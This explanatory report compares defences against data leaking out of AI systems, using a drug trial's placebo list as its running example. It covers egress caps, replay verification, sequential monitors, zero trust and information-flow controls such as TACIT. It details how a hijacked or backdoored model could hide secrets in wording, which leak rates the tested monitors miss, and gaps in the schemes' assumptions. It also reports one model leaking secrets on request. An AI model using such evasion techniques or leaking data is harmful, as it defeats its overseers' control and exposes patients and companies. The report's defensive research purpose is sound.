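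A 256-bit encryption key is 32 bytes long and fits in one short message. Under the same cap, more than 300 million such keys could leave every day. To delay one key for 100 days, the developer would have to limit outgoing data to about two and a half bits a day, and sending one ordinary character of text would then take about three days.

The drug company has assets at both extremes. Suppose its trial has 2,000 patients, and the company sets a cap of 1 MB a day, more than twice what its letters need. The table compares this cap with the developer's, assuming that data leaves at a steady rate and that a leak uses the whole allowance.

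| Asset | Size | At 10 GB a day | At 1 MB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | 1 TB | 100 days | About 2,700 years |
| Patients' scans | 500 GB | 50 days | About 1,400 years |
| Written patient records | 100 MB | 14 minutes | 100 days |
| Placebo list, one bit per patient | 250 bytes | 2 milliseconds | 22 seconds |
| One patient's treatment | 1 bit | 1 microsecond | A hundredth of a second |

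The smaller cap would be well worth having because it makes theft of the scans impractical and gives the company about three months to notice someone copying the full set of records. But it gives the placebo list no useful protection, and a tighter cap wouldn't help, because a single day's letters contain 1,600 times as much data as the list. One patient's written records, at about 50 KB, would also fit within a day's allowance. The interim finding that could move the share price may be a single bit, since an investor might only need to know whether the drug is working.

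### The small message criterion

Covert-channel researchers raised the same objection to the 1985 thresholds. Millen points out that an organization's most valuable information may be a 512-bit encryption key. At 1 bit per second, which the thresholds treated as acceptable, the key would leak in less than nine minutes.

Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, show that even a capacity of zero doesn't protect a short secret. Capacity is the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably, and it is an average over the long run. They imagine a channel that takes 1 tick of the clock to send the first bit, 2 ticks for the second, 4 for the third, and so on, doubling each time. Sending *n* bits takes

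1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(*n*−1) = 2^*n* − 1 ticks.

The average rate is therefore *n* / (2^*n* − 1), which approaches zero as *n* grows, so the channel's capacity is zero. But a four-bit message arrives without error after 15 ticks.

Moskowitz and Kang propose a "small message criterion" for designers to use alongside capacity. It specifies the message length in bits, the leak time and the accuracy that the designer will tolerate. Accuracy matters because a damaged message may no longer be a threat. In the drug company's case, however, a placebo list with a tenth of its entries wrong would still do most of the harm.

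Proctor and Neumann object more generally to tolerating slow leaks, because adding delay or noise to a channel postpones a leak without preventing it. In one of their examples, noise reduces a channel to a millionth of a usable bit per second, and an attacker still gets the answer to a yes-or-no question in less than twelve days. They suspect that the 1985 criteria accepted slow channels only because nobody knew how to build practical systems without them.

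They allow that a low rate can help if the secret expires before the leak is complete, or if the data has a price and stealing it that slowly would be unprofitable. Both exceptions could apply to some of the drug company's data. Its interim results lose their trading value once they are public, and the company can estimate what they would be worth to a trader before then. But if a one-bit result has to stay secret for six months, the channel would have to carry less than one bit in that time, which is too little for any company to answer its mail.

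*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* separates "fixed-source" systems, which fail if a small, fixed amount of information leaks, from "continuous-source" systems, which fail only if information leaks at a high enough rate. A system that protects a key is fixed-source. Model weights don't fit either category exactly, because their size is fixed but so large that the leak rate determines whether stealing them is practical.

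### What a low cap costs

Slowing a leak usually slows legitimate work too, as noted in the 1985 chapter. Moskowitz and Kang calculate the slowdown for a database that accepts an update only if all 15 of its users agree. One user could signal to another by refusing updates, so the designer might obscure the signal by making refusals more common. If each user refuses 10% of the time, a legitimate update needs about 5 attempts on average. At 30%, it needs about 210.

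A cap on outgoing data limits how much a company can sell if its product is a language model's output. The company can set a very low limit on machines that only store the weights, but the servers that answer customers also need the weights, and they have to send the answers out. If a million customers each receive 10 KB of text a day, the answers use up the whole 10 GB allowance. With 100 million customers, the company has to let out 1 TB a day, which is the size of the weight file. Customers would notice if a thief took over all that traffic, because their answers would stop, but the thief could try to hide data inside the answers. Re-running the model to check its answers, as Rinberg and colleagues propose, would reduce how much data a thief could hide in each answer without reducing how many answers the company can sell.

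Answers can be valuable even if they hide nothing, because a competitor can train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and training on them produces a real improvement on tests of high-risk abilities. At 100 KB each, that many transcripts would use only a tenth of the 10 GB daily allowance. Anthropic's defenses therefore change what the transcripts contain. For example, a smaller model paraphrases some of the text that the main model writes between its actions. These defenses clearly reduced the benefit of training on the transcripts for coding and cyber tasks, but the results for biology were mixed, and Anthropic doesn't yet consider the defenses highly robust against deliberate attempts to bypass them.

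A cap would disrupt the drug company much less because it sends so little data. The limit would mainly cause trouble on unusual days, such as when the company has to send long documents about a safety problem to every hospital at once. Someone would need authority to raise the cap that day, and the company would have to trust that person as much as it trusts the counter that tracks outgoing data.

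## The case for re-running the model to check its outputs

In replay verification, a trusted machine runs the same model on the same question and checks whether the letter matches what the model writes. If an intruder on the server has altered some of the words to carry a message, those words won't match. The check doesn't require a tight cap on outgoing data or any understanding of the letter. This is useful because a cap can't protect the placebo list, and a monitor that judges letters can stop the list only if it recognizes it.

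A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, mainly because the software picks words partly at random. A company can make that randomness repeatable.

### How a seed determines the next token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the logits into probabilities, and a sampler picks a token at random according to those probabilities.

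Suppose a hospital has asked about a warm batch, and the model has written "The batch should be". For the next token, it gives "discarded" a probability of 55%, "returned" 30% and "kept" 15%. The sampler can lay these end to end on a line from 0 to 1, so that "discarded" covers 0 to 0.55, "returned" covers 0.55 to 0.85 and "kept" covers the rest. It then draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose range contains it, so a draw of 0.62 gives "returned".

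The draws look random, but a generator computes them from a starting number, called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same draws in the same order. Someone who has the model, the question, the settings and the seed can therefore repeat every choice and should get the same letter.

Many systems, including the widely used program vLLM, sample with the Gumbel-Max trick, which gives the same probabilities but runs faster on graphics chips (GPUs). The program uses the seed to generate a random number *g* for every token in the vocabulary, and picks the token with the largest value of

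*ℓ* + *Tg*,

where *ℓ* is the token's logit and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the randomness matters. The seed fixes every *g*, so a replay can differ only if the logits do.

### Why a few tokens still differ

The logits do differ slightly, because computers round. If a computer keeps three significant figures, 1230 + 4 rounds to 1230, and adding another 4 still leaves 1230. If it adds the two 4s first, 1230 + 8 rounds to 1240. Computing a model's logits takes an enormous number of additions, so changing the order of those additions can change the last digits of the logits.

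Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the order usually changes because the server is handling a different number of requests at once, and the software splits up its sums differently for small and large batches. People often blame parallel processors that finish at unpredictable times, but a server that receives the same set of requests will normally compute exactly the same results. If the drug company's server answers a hospital's question on a busy Monday morning and the verifier repeats the question alone that night, the logits might differ slightly.

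A tiny numerical difference between the original run and the replay changes the chosen token only when the random draw falls very close to the boundary between two candidates. If the boundary between "discarded" and "returned" moves from 0.5500 to 0.5501, a draw of 0.62 still gives "returned", but a draw of 0.55005 now gives "discarded". *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly between the two runs. Where tokens differed, there were typically only two or three candidates.

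One changed token could still spoil the comparison, since the model would write everything after it in response to different text. The verifier therefore feeds the model the question and the whole original letter, instead of having it write a new one, and works out which token the seed would have produced at each position, given the original text before it. This also takes less computing time than writing the letter did, because a model can process all the positions of an existing text at once, often with three to five times the throughput.

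Karvonen and colleagues measure how bad a mismatch is by comparing the token the verifier would have picked, *v*, with the token the server sent, *s*:

*δ* = (*ℓ*ᵥ + *Tg*ᵥ) − (*ℓ*ₛ + *Tg*ₛ).

The result is zero if the tokens match and small if they were nearly tied. Rounding can't plausibly explain a large result. The measure also has everyday uses, so a company might build a verifier before it has any intruder to worry about. For example, after 300 tokens, the measure almost perfectly distinguished a server running a compressed, 4-bit version of a model from one running the original.

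### The server and the warden

In a November 2025 paper, Rinberg and colleagues frame the problem as a security game, a formal contest that defines what a thief would have to achieve. The server corresponds to Simmons's prisoner and the verifier to the warden.

In the game, the server receives a seed and a random string of *n* bits, which stands for the stolen data. The intruder controls the server and can send any reply. The warden examines the reply and the seed, then either flags the reply or lets it through. If the reply passes, an accomplice outside tries to recover the string from it, and the intruder wins only if every bit is right. The warden's policy is (*α*, *ε*)-secure if it flags an honest reply with probability at most *α* and no intruder can win with probability more than *ε* above the 2^−*n* chance of guessing the string.

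The game's rules favor the intruder. In the standard version, the accomplice also has the seed and can know the model's exact probabilities for every token. A real accomplice might have neither, so a limit that holds in the game should hold comfortably in practice.

In the real system, a gateway between the users and the model's server logs every question, reply and seed, along with the model and code versions. An isolated verification server re-runs a random sample of the logged replies on a trusted copy of the model, and the security team reviews any large discrepancies.

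The verifier scores each token by its fixed-seed sampling likelihood (FSSL). This is the probability that an honest server with this seed would have sent this token, allowing for ordinary rounding noise. The rule is to flag a token *t* with seed *σ* if

FSSL(*t* | *σ*) < *τ*,

where the company sets the threshold *τ* by testing harmless traffic. With a draw of 0.62, "returned" has a likelihood near 1 and "discarded" has one near 0. With a draw of 0.55005 both are plausible, and the verifier has to accept either.

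### Counting the acceptable replies

Information can leak only through the choice among replies that the warden has to accept, and Theorem 5.1 in the paper limits the leak by counting those replies. If the warden would accept just four replies to a question, the accomplice can learn at most two bits from the one that arrives, whatever the code. With *S* acceptable replies, the limit is log₂ *S* bits.

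For the theorem, the warden judges the whole reply. It rejects any reply of *L* tokens that an honest server would produce with probability below 2^(−*Lr*), where *r* is the number of bits of surprise it tolerates per token. No more than 2^(*Lr*) replies can pass, because otherwise their probabilities would add up to more than 1. The intruder's advantage over guessing is therefore at most

*ε* = (*S* − 1) / 2^*n* ≤ (2^(*Lr*) − 1) / 2^*n*.

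When *Lr* is much smaller than *n*, the reply is too short to carry the secret, and the intruder has almost no chance of getting it out. The theorem holds however the intruder hides the message, which matters because a hidden message can, in theory, be undetectable to any practical monitor.

The theorem also gives an upper limit on the false-alarm rate, but that limit is above 100% unless *r* is larger than the number of bits needed to name any token in the vocabulary, about 17 for the Qwen model in the tests. A warden with *r* set that high would not restrict the leak at all, so the company has to measure the false-alarm rate instead.

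Rinberg and colleagues also consider an accomplice who doesn't have the seed. In their experiments, about 2% of positions allowed more than one token, usually two. From this, another of their theorems gives a leak of little more than 0.02 bits per token. The theorem assumes a long seed, fresh randomness that depends on each token already sent, and an intruder with too little time to search for favorable replies. It also treats the positions as independent, which Rinberg and colleagues call a simplification. A hostile prompt might leave a choice at more than 2% of positions.

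### What the measurements found

The tests ran four open-weight models (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B) on 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, with replies of up to 500 tokens. Rinberg and colleagues counted how many tokens the verifier would have accepted at each position and calculated the most information those choices could carry. This is the right way to find an upper limit, since staging a theft would have shown only how much one thief could get out.

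On the largest model, the likelihood score gave about 0.1% of honest tokens the worst possible rating, so a second check uses the token's rank among the model's raw logits. A low-scoring token is "suspicious" if it ranks near the top and "dangerous" if it ranks further down. With the cutoff at rank eight, a suspicious token can carry at most 3 bits, compared with about 17 for a dangerous one.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, report that the combined check held the leak on Qwen3-30B-A3B below 0.5% of the theoretical maximum. Its false-positive rate was below 0.01%, meaning it wrongly flagged fewer than one honest token in 10,000.

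If a developer sends out 1,000 GB of text a day and doesn't verify it, a thief could in the worst case steal a 1 TB model in about one day. If replay limits the thief to 0.5% of that output, the thief gets 5 GB a day and needs 200 days. The developer would have much more time to stop the theft through egress limits and investigation, but the 200-fold improvement probably overstates the benefit of replay. It assumes that without replay the thief would use all 17 bits of every token, which would make the replies gibberish. A thief who had to write readable text would be much slower even without replay.

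The number of days also depends on how much text the developer sends. Cankaya and colleagues convert the 0.5% into about 0.1 bits per token and apply it to a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. The leak could reach 40 megabits a second, enough to steal 1 TB in under three days. They describe this as a worst case, with every GPU fully busy and every reply under the attacker's control. But it shows that replay limits the leak per token, so more data can leak when a developer sells more tokens.

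### Removing the noise

A company can reduce the leak further by making its server's outputs more repeatable. When Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, the replies branched at about 5% of the points in the tree of possible texts. When they ran a Llama model themselves on a machine doing little else, the figure was 0.2%.

Software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size can eliminate this noise on fixed hardware. Thinking Machines showed how to build it, though the early version slowed the model noticeably. According to Cankaya and colleagues, DeepSeek has since released such software for its V4 model, with supposedly minimal slowdown. If only one reply is acceptable, *S* is 1 and log₂ *S* is zero, so the words of the reply can't carry any extra information.

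This is hard for a large developer with several kinds of chip and many versions of its software. It is much easier for the drug company, which owns the server and could buy an identical machine for the verifier. At 200 letters a day, it can also tolerate a slower model. Karvonen and colleagues found that matching the hardware and software also makes small deviations easier to detect. In their tests, one honest setup that ran a model under different software produced mismatches about as large as those from deliberately changing the model's numerical precision.

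### How many replies to check

A large developer can replay a random sample of messages instead of all of them. If one message in a hundred is bad, the chance that *n* random checks include no bad messages is 0.99^*n*, which falls to 1% at about 460 checks. Collecting at least 100 bad messages with 99% confidence takes about 12,460 checks. Neither number grows with total traffic. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that one verification GPU could be enough for roughly 200,000 GPUs that answer customers.

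These figures assume that the thief keeps sending bad messages and that the verifier can recognize a bad message when it checks one. Both assumptions are reasonable for a theft of weights, which takes a great many messages, but poor for the placebo list. A thief might need only a few messages to send the list, and a company that checked one message in a hundred would probably check none of those few.

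The drug company should therefore replay every letter before it goes out. Rinberg and colleagues mainly describe a system that detects leaks afterwards, but they suggest a developer could also hold outgoing traffic and regenerate any reply that fails the check. Doing this for 200 letters a day would take very little computing.

### What the scheme takes on trust

Replay moves the company's trust from the model's server to the gateway, the logs and the verifier. Rinberg and colleagues are open about what this requires:

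1. The verifier is honest. An intruder who controls it can approve any reply.
2. The logs are complete and correct. The verifier can't check a reply that is missing from the log. If the log holds an honest letter and the hospital receives a different one, the check passes.
3. Nobody can predict or influence which replies the verifier will check. An intruder who could would leave those replies alone and leak through the others.
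4. The verifier is not itself an exit. It holds the model and the logged letters, so an intruder who reached it could steal from there instead. It needs to send out little more than a verdict, which makes a very low egress limit practical.
5. Nobody has tampered with the randomness. An intruder who controls the seed has a choice of honest-looking replies, and the replay will match any of them.
6. There are no side channels. The check covers the words of a reply, so information in its timing passes straight through.

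The paper is inconsistent about the fifth. Its threat model lets outside users choose their own seeds, while its appendix says no adversary may choose or influence a seed. A company should follow the appendix and have the gateway generate the seeds.

A verifier is easier to protect than the server it checks. It can run slowly, use simple code that rarely changes, and have almost no network access. A company could also run several verifiers, each managed by a separate team. But an intruder skilled enough to take over the main server may well try the verifier next, and if the same administrators can change both, the verifier adds much less protection than it seems to.

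The first assumption is hardest to meet when the parties distrust each other's machines, as two countries checking an AI agreement might. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes letting one side repeat the computation inside an enclosure that the other side controls, or prove the result mathematically without revealing the data. One such proof system would need weeks of computing for a single 2,000-token reply, based on estimates that Karvonen and colleagues cite, so the enclosures look more practical for now.

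### Adding up weak evidence

Rinberg and colleagues score individual tokens and leave the company to decide when a set of odd tokens justifies an alarm. This is a serious gap. At one false flag per 10,000 tokens, the drug company, which sends roughly 100,000 tokens a day, will get about ten false flags a day. If it ignores isolated flags, a thief can avoid detection by leaking data slowly.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, combine the evidence from many replies. They first study harmless traffic from a server they trust. Simply counting the replies with a mismatch would be nearly useless, because between 41% and 87% of harmless replies had at least one. They also record the width of the gap between the two leading tokens, because rounding rarely reverses a wide gap.

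The monitor works like a gambler betting that something is wrong. It starts with evidence of 1, and after each reply multiplies it by

1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*).

Here *A* is 1 if the reply contains a mismatch at or above a certain gap and 0 otherwise. The number *q* is a cautious upper estimate of how often such mismatches occur in harmless traffic. The stake, *λ*, depends only on earlier replies. If *q* is 10% and the stake is 5, a reply with such a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and a reply without one halves it. The monitor runs seven of these bets, each with a different minimum gap, and averages them.

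On harmless traffic, the odds are never in the gambler's favor, so someone who starts with $1 has at most a 1-in-200 chance of ever reaching $200. The monitor raises its alarm at 200, so the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 0.5%. Allowing another 0.5% for the possibility that the estimates of *q* were too low brings the total to at most 1% over the monitor's entire life, whereas an ordinary 1% false-positive rate applies to each reply separately.

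The guarantee depends on the traffic staying similar to what it was during calibration. If a safety recall changed what hospitals were asking, the drug company would need to recalibrate the monitor. It would also need to be confident that nobody had compromised the server during calibration, or the monitor would learn to treat the leak as normal.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested four models against simulated intruders, using 1,000 sequences of 250 replies for each setting. In the easier case, where the intruder did not know the seed, the monitor caught the intruder in every sequence on every model, after a median of 6 to 14 replies, and never raised an alarm on harmless traffic. However, each model's sequences were reshuffled samples from the same 250 replies, so these results are weaker evidence than 1,000 separate trials would be.

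In the harder case, the intruder knew the seed. The table shows the share of sequences in which the monitor raised an alarm, at three leak rates for each model.

| Model | Slowest leak | Middle | Fastest leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% at 0.007 bits per token | 46% at 0.018 | 100% at 0.036 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% at 0.010 | 100% at 0.026 | 100% at 0.047 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% at 0.010 | 0% at 0.024 | 2% at 0.046 |
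| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% at 0.007 | 0% at 0.017 | 0% at 0.030 |

The monitor did badly on the last two models because their honest replays were noisier. About 1.7% of their tokens failed to match, compared with around 0.5% for the other two, and more of the mismatches had wide gaps. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, and a small rounding difference may change which part they use. Four models are too few to show that this causes the extra noise, but the differences between them show that a company has to measure the noise on its own system before it relies on replay.

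Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested the older per-token check, raising an alarm at the first "dangerous" token. It fired on between 98% and 100% of the harmless sequences and missed the easier attack completely. They chose the alarm rule themselves because Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed one. The false alarms are to be expected, since each harmless sequence contained roughly 50,000 to 110,000 tokens and a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would produce about 5 to 11 false flags in each. The result also fits the lower reading of the false-positive rate, because a rate of 1% would have produced hundreds of false flags per sequence.

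### What a small leak can carry

The fastest leak that the monitor never caught ran at 0.0304 bits per token. At that rate a 256-bit encryption key takes

256 / 0.0304 ≈ 8,400 tokens,

and a 1 TB model, which is 8 × 10¹² bits, takes

8 × 10¹² / 0.0304 ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁴ tokens.

At about four characters per token, a developer sending 1,000 GB of text a day would need nearly three years to send that many tokens. Cankaya and colleagues' fully loaded cluster would need about eight days. Replay can therefore make stealing a large model very slow at many developers, though perhaps not at the biggest.

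Sending the key takes only about 17 of the drug company's letters. Sending the 2,000-bit placebo list takes about 130, which is less than a day's mail. The 250 replies in the undetected test had room for about 2,100 bits, slightly more than the whole list. At the tested rates, even the easier intruder would have leaked between 130 and 740 bits before the median alarm, which on three of the four models is more than an encryption key.

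Accumulating evidence is too slow for short secrets, so the company needs to remove the noise in order to reject any mismatch. The drug company could plausibly do this.

### When the replay repeats the leak

Even if re-running the model reproduced its outputs exactly, the check would miss any leak that is part of the model's normal behavior, because the re-run would contain the same leak and the outputs would match.

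Re-running the model does not catch a hijacking. If someone has planted an instruction in the trial files, the verifier's copy of the model reads the same instruction and writes the same letter. Whether re-running catches a fault in the weights depends on when the fault arrived. If an intruder altered the weights on the server after the company had made the verifier's copy, the two machines' outputs would differ and the company would find out. If the fault came with the supplier's file, both machines have it, and the verifier will approve a letter containing the placebo list because its own copy writes the same letter.

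## The case for controls inside the zone

A model can't leak a placebo list it has never read. This holds even if the fault came with the supplier's file, in which case a replay would repeat the leak, and even if the model could hide the list too well for any reader to spot. Supporters of controls inside the zone therefore want the company to decide, file by file, what the model may read and do, and to treat the exit as a second line of defense.

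Supporters of controls inside the zone object that the perimeter leaves the hardest decision until last. If the drug company gives its model every trial file and watches only the letters, the monitor has to work out what a four-paragraph letter reveals about the forty files behind it. Checking each file before the model gets access is easier. For example, a fixed rule can decide whether a letter about a warm batch requires the placebo list. An insider with wide access can also do damage without sending anything, such as by altering a patient's record.

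### Zero trust

Security engineers call this approach "zero trust" when they apply it to company networks, and Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) set it out for NIST in *Zero Trust Architecture*. Companies with a traditional perimeter gave anyone who logged in broad access to resources, so an intruder who got past the perimeter could move freely between machines. Under zero trust, companies assume that an attacker is already inside and give nobody extra access for being on the company's own network.

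Rose and colleagues compare the older arrangement to an airport. Passengers go through one security checkpoint, and the airport then treats everyone near the boarding gates as trusted. Rose and colleagues call such an area an implicit trust zone and want it to be as small as possible, because a checkpoint can't apply rules to what happens beyond it. For the drug company, this means moving the checks from the edge of the sensitive zone to each file store and tool.

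In each check, a policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point opens or refuses the connection. The decision can depend on who is asking, the state of their machine, the time, their past behavior and how sensitive the data is. The company grants access for one session at a time, with only the rights the job needs, and permission to use one resource doesn't carry over to another.

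The name "zero trust" is a little misleading, since a company that adopts it still depends completely on its decision points. The company can also keep its perimeter, and Rose and colleagues expect most organizations to combine the two approaches.

### What governments advise for AI agents

Official guidance in 2026 endorses zero trust for agents but leaves much of the detail open. In February, NIST's draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public how zero-trust principles could apply to an agent's permissions, how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, and how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several places. These are basic questions for the drug company, whose model may have to read some files before it can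 identify which others it needs.

On May 1, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced guidance from six agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), recommends that organizations give each agent its own cryptographic identity, separate high-risk agents from the rest, and check permissions at every use instead of once at startup. It also recommends monitoring an agent's internal operations as well as its inputs and outputs, which a monitor at the exit can't do alone.

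The agencies illustrate the danger with a hypothetical procurement agent. The organization gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only when it deploys the agent. An intruder who compromises one minor tool gains all the agent's rights, and the logs look normal because every action uses a trusted identity.

The same guidance says organizations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. On a plain reading, this means the drug company shouldn't give an agent any access to its trial files. The agencies therefore support strict internal controls but don't claim that these controls make sensitive work safe.

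### Permissions for a single reply

Least privilege is easiest to apply to one letter at a time. The table shows what the drug company's model might need for three questions.

| Hospital's question | Files the model may read | Files it doesn't need |
|---|---|---|
| Can we use a batch that arrived warm? | The batch's temperature log and the storage limits | All patient records |
| May this patient with weak kidneys stay on the drug? | That patient's kidney results and the trial's kidney rules | The patient's treatment and everyone else's records |
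| What did the last safety review conclude? | The summary approved for hospitals | The interim results behind it |

For all three, the model needs one tool to search those files and another to save a draft. It doesn't need to send mail, browse the web or edit the trial files. It doesn't need to choose an address either, because the gate can return the letter to whichever hospital asked. The permissions should expire when the draft is finished.

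A trusted program has to set these permissions, since a hijacked model would request broader ones. The hospital's login limits the permissions the program can set to that hospital's own patients. If the model follows a planted instruction to open another hospital's record, the file store denies access.

Suppose the model starts each letter without any memory of earlier ones, and can read only what the asking hospital is entitled to know. It can still hide messages in the wording, but they can't reveal another hospital's secrets because the model doesn't have them. Controls at the exit can't give the company this protection, which covers even a one-bit secret and doesn't require the company to recognize the hidden message.

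Some useful work doesn't fit this arrangement. A model that sees only one hospital's patients can't notice that three hospitals have reported the same side effect. If the company gives the model access to data from all three, permissions on individual steps are no longer enough. The model may be allowed to read one hospital's file and to write to another hospital, and those two steps together can leak the file's contents. The company therefore needs rules about where data may go after the model has read it.

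### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined the strictest such rule in 1982. They divided a system's inputs and outputs into "high" ones, which are secret, and "low" ones, which an outsider can see. A system satisfies noninterference if the same low inputs always produce the same low outputs, whatever the high inputs are.

In the drug company's case, the hospital's question *q* is a low input, the trial files *s* are high inputs, and the letter is a low output. Noninterference requires that

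letter(*q*, *s*₁) = letter(*q*, *s*₂)

for every question and every two versions of the files, with the same seed each time.

Suppose the trial's rules say that a patient must stop taking the drug if their kidney score falls below 30. In one version of the files the patient's score is 25, and in the other it is 70. The correct letter tells the hospital to stop the drug in the first case and continue it in the second, which violates noninterference. A model could satisfy noninterference by sending every hospital the same form letter, but the company wants answers that depend on its files.

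The company therefore has to say which dependence it permits. Computer scientists call this declassification. If *D*(*s*) stands for the facts in the files that this letter may reveal, the relaxed rule is

letter(*q*, *s*₁) = letter(*q*, *s*₂) whenever *D*(*s*₁) = *D*(*s*₂).

For the kidney question, *D* contains the patient's score and the trial's rules. The letter may change if the score changes, but it must stay the same, word for word, if patients are swapped between the drug and the placebo, because the swap leaves *D* the same. A letter with part of the placebo list hidden in its phrasing would violate this requirement, because a different list would have produced different phrasing.

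The company could use this as a test by re-running the model with the same seed and a scrambled placebo list. Unlike an ordinary replay, this could expose a fault that came with the supplier's file. But an unchanged letter would show only that one scrambling made no difference. If the letter shouldn't depend on the list at all, it is simpler not to give the model access to the list.

Deciding what belongs in *D* takes judgment. The conclusion of a safety review depends on the secret interim results, so somebody has to approve the wording that hospitals may see. A doctor may need to know in an emergency whether a patient received the drug, so the company has to decide who can authorize disclosing it. Even if an average over many patients is harmless, the same average for a hospital with only two patients may reveal information about both.

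*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) adapts the relaxed rule to agents that read hostile text. The test compares an agent's behavior on a hostile document with its behavior on a harmless one that carries the same permitted information. The agent passes if the hostile document changes the chance of a forbidden output by no more than a small amount, *ε*. The paper also distinguishes describing a boundary from enforcing it. A prompt that tells the model to ignore other hospitals' records only describes a boundary, since the model may disobey, whereas removing those records before the model starts writing enforces it.

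### A compiler that checks where data may go

In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) enforce such a boundary with a programming language. They assume the main model, which runs on somebody else's servers, may be fully cooperating with an attacker. Their system, TACIT, never shows that model the classified text. Instead, the model writes a program that handles the text, and a compiler checks the program before it runs.

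The check depends on capabilities, which are values in the program that give permission to do something, such as writing to a file or contacting a server. The language is Scala 3, and its compiler can record which capabilities a piece of code uses as part of that code's type. Code that uses none is "pure", meaning it can calculate a result but can't send or save anything.

A file from a classified folder arrives inside a wrapper called Classified. The program can apply a function to the contents only if the function is pure, and the result comes back in a new wrapper. If the model writes a function that copies the contents to an ordinary file, the compiler rejects the program. If the program prints the wrapped value, the user sees the contents but the main model receives only asterisks.

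Summarizing a document requires something that can read it, so TACIT passes the wrapped text to another language model, which the company runs locally and trusts. The local model has no tools and keeps no history, and TACIT wraps that model's answer too. In one scenario, the main model compares a set of secret contracts without reading them. It writes a program that fetches the contracts, finds the differences, has the local model summarize them and saves the summary to an approved file.

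The drug company could have its untrusted model plan each reply this way, while a trusted local model reads the patient's record and writes the letter. This protects the record from the planner. But the letter stays wrapped until somebody with permission reveals it, so the company still has to decide whether to let it out. The local model also now reads the record and writes the letter, which is what made the original model a worry. If it has a fault, it can hide secrets in the letter.

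Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of secrets. They ran 131 trials with each of two main models. Of each 131, 120 contained planted instructions, and in the other 11 the user asked for secrets directly or under false pretenses.

| Main model | Trials without a leak, with wrappers | Trials without a leak, no wrappers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.5% |
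| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 91.6% |

Without the wrappers, MiniMax leaked secrets in 8 of the 11 trials where the user asked for them. The wrappers worked equally well for a model that resisted such requests and one that mostly didn't, as a control that doesn't depend on the model's behavior should.

The guarantee is not yet complete. Researchers have machine-checked proofs for the underlying type system, but they have not yet proved that TACIT's restricted version of Scala delivers everything the design needs. The company also has to trust the compiler, the capability library, the software that runs the programs and any library code that a programmer has manually marked as safe. The compiler doesn't check outside programs that the agent starts. TACIT also doesn't prevent leaks through timing, and one leaked bit is enough to reveal a single patient's treatment.

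### Authority that depends on the source

Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, addresses hijacking by fixing how much authority a piece of text has before the model reads it, based only on where the text came from. The tested version has four levels: the operator's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents, and material from the web. For the drug company, these could be the company's task description, the hospital's message, the trial files, and any outside pages.

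A small piece of ordinary code, the monitor, applies five rules:

1. Text made from several sources takes the level of the least trusted one.
2. Only a separate token, which text can't forge, can raise a level.
3. An action goes ahead only if the inputs controlling it have a high enough level.
4. Everything the system writes carries its level with it, so text can't lose its label along the way.
5. The task comes from the highest-level instruction present.

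If somebody plants an instruction in the trial files to mail a record elsewhere, it has only the authority of a retrieved document, which is too low to permit sending anything. This is true however the instruction is worded and however the model reacts to it, even if the supplier trained the model to obey such instructions.

Shkolnikov proved this by having a program check all 8,729 configurations up to a certain size, then showing mathematically that the result extends to longer chains of inputs. No low-level text can change the task or authorize an action. The proof doesn't cover the words of the answer. Those words are the lesser danger for an agent that makes payments, but the drug company's leak would be in them.

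Shkolnikov tries to protect the answer by having the model rewrite low-level text as plain facts without commands, and then labeling each piece with its level. On new test cases, this raised the share of planted instructions that failed from 27% to 94%. The share was 87% when another model adapted its attacks to the defense, in a test with 30 scenarios per type of attack. The measured drop in quality was about 4%, but this comes from just 30 ordinary tasks. The model completed 22 of them with the defense and 23 without it.

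All these tests used a sound model, an unmodified Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters. The same model does the rewriting, so the 94% is weak evidence about a model with a fault in its weights. The proof does apply to a faulty model, as long as the company can trust the monitor, whoever assigns each text its level, and the program that carries out actions.

### What the inner controls cost

The loss of usefulness is hard to measure because it depends on the task. On standard customer-service tests, models that wrote programs for TACIT scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher than models that called tools in the usual way. On a set of software repairs, one model's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7%. These results mainly measure the effect of having to write programs that pass the compiler, because the tests didn't require the model to work without seeing the data.

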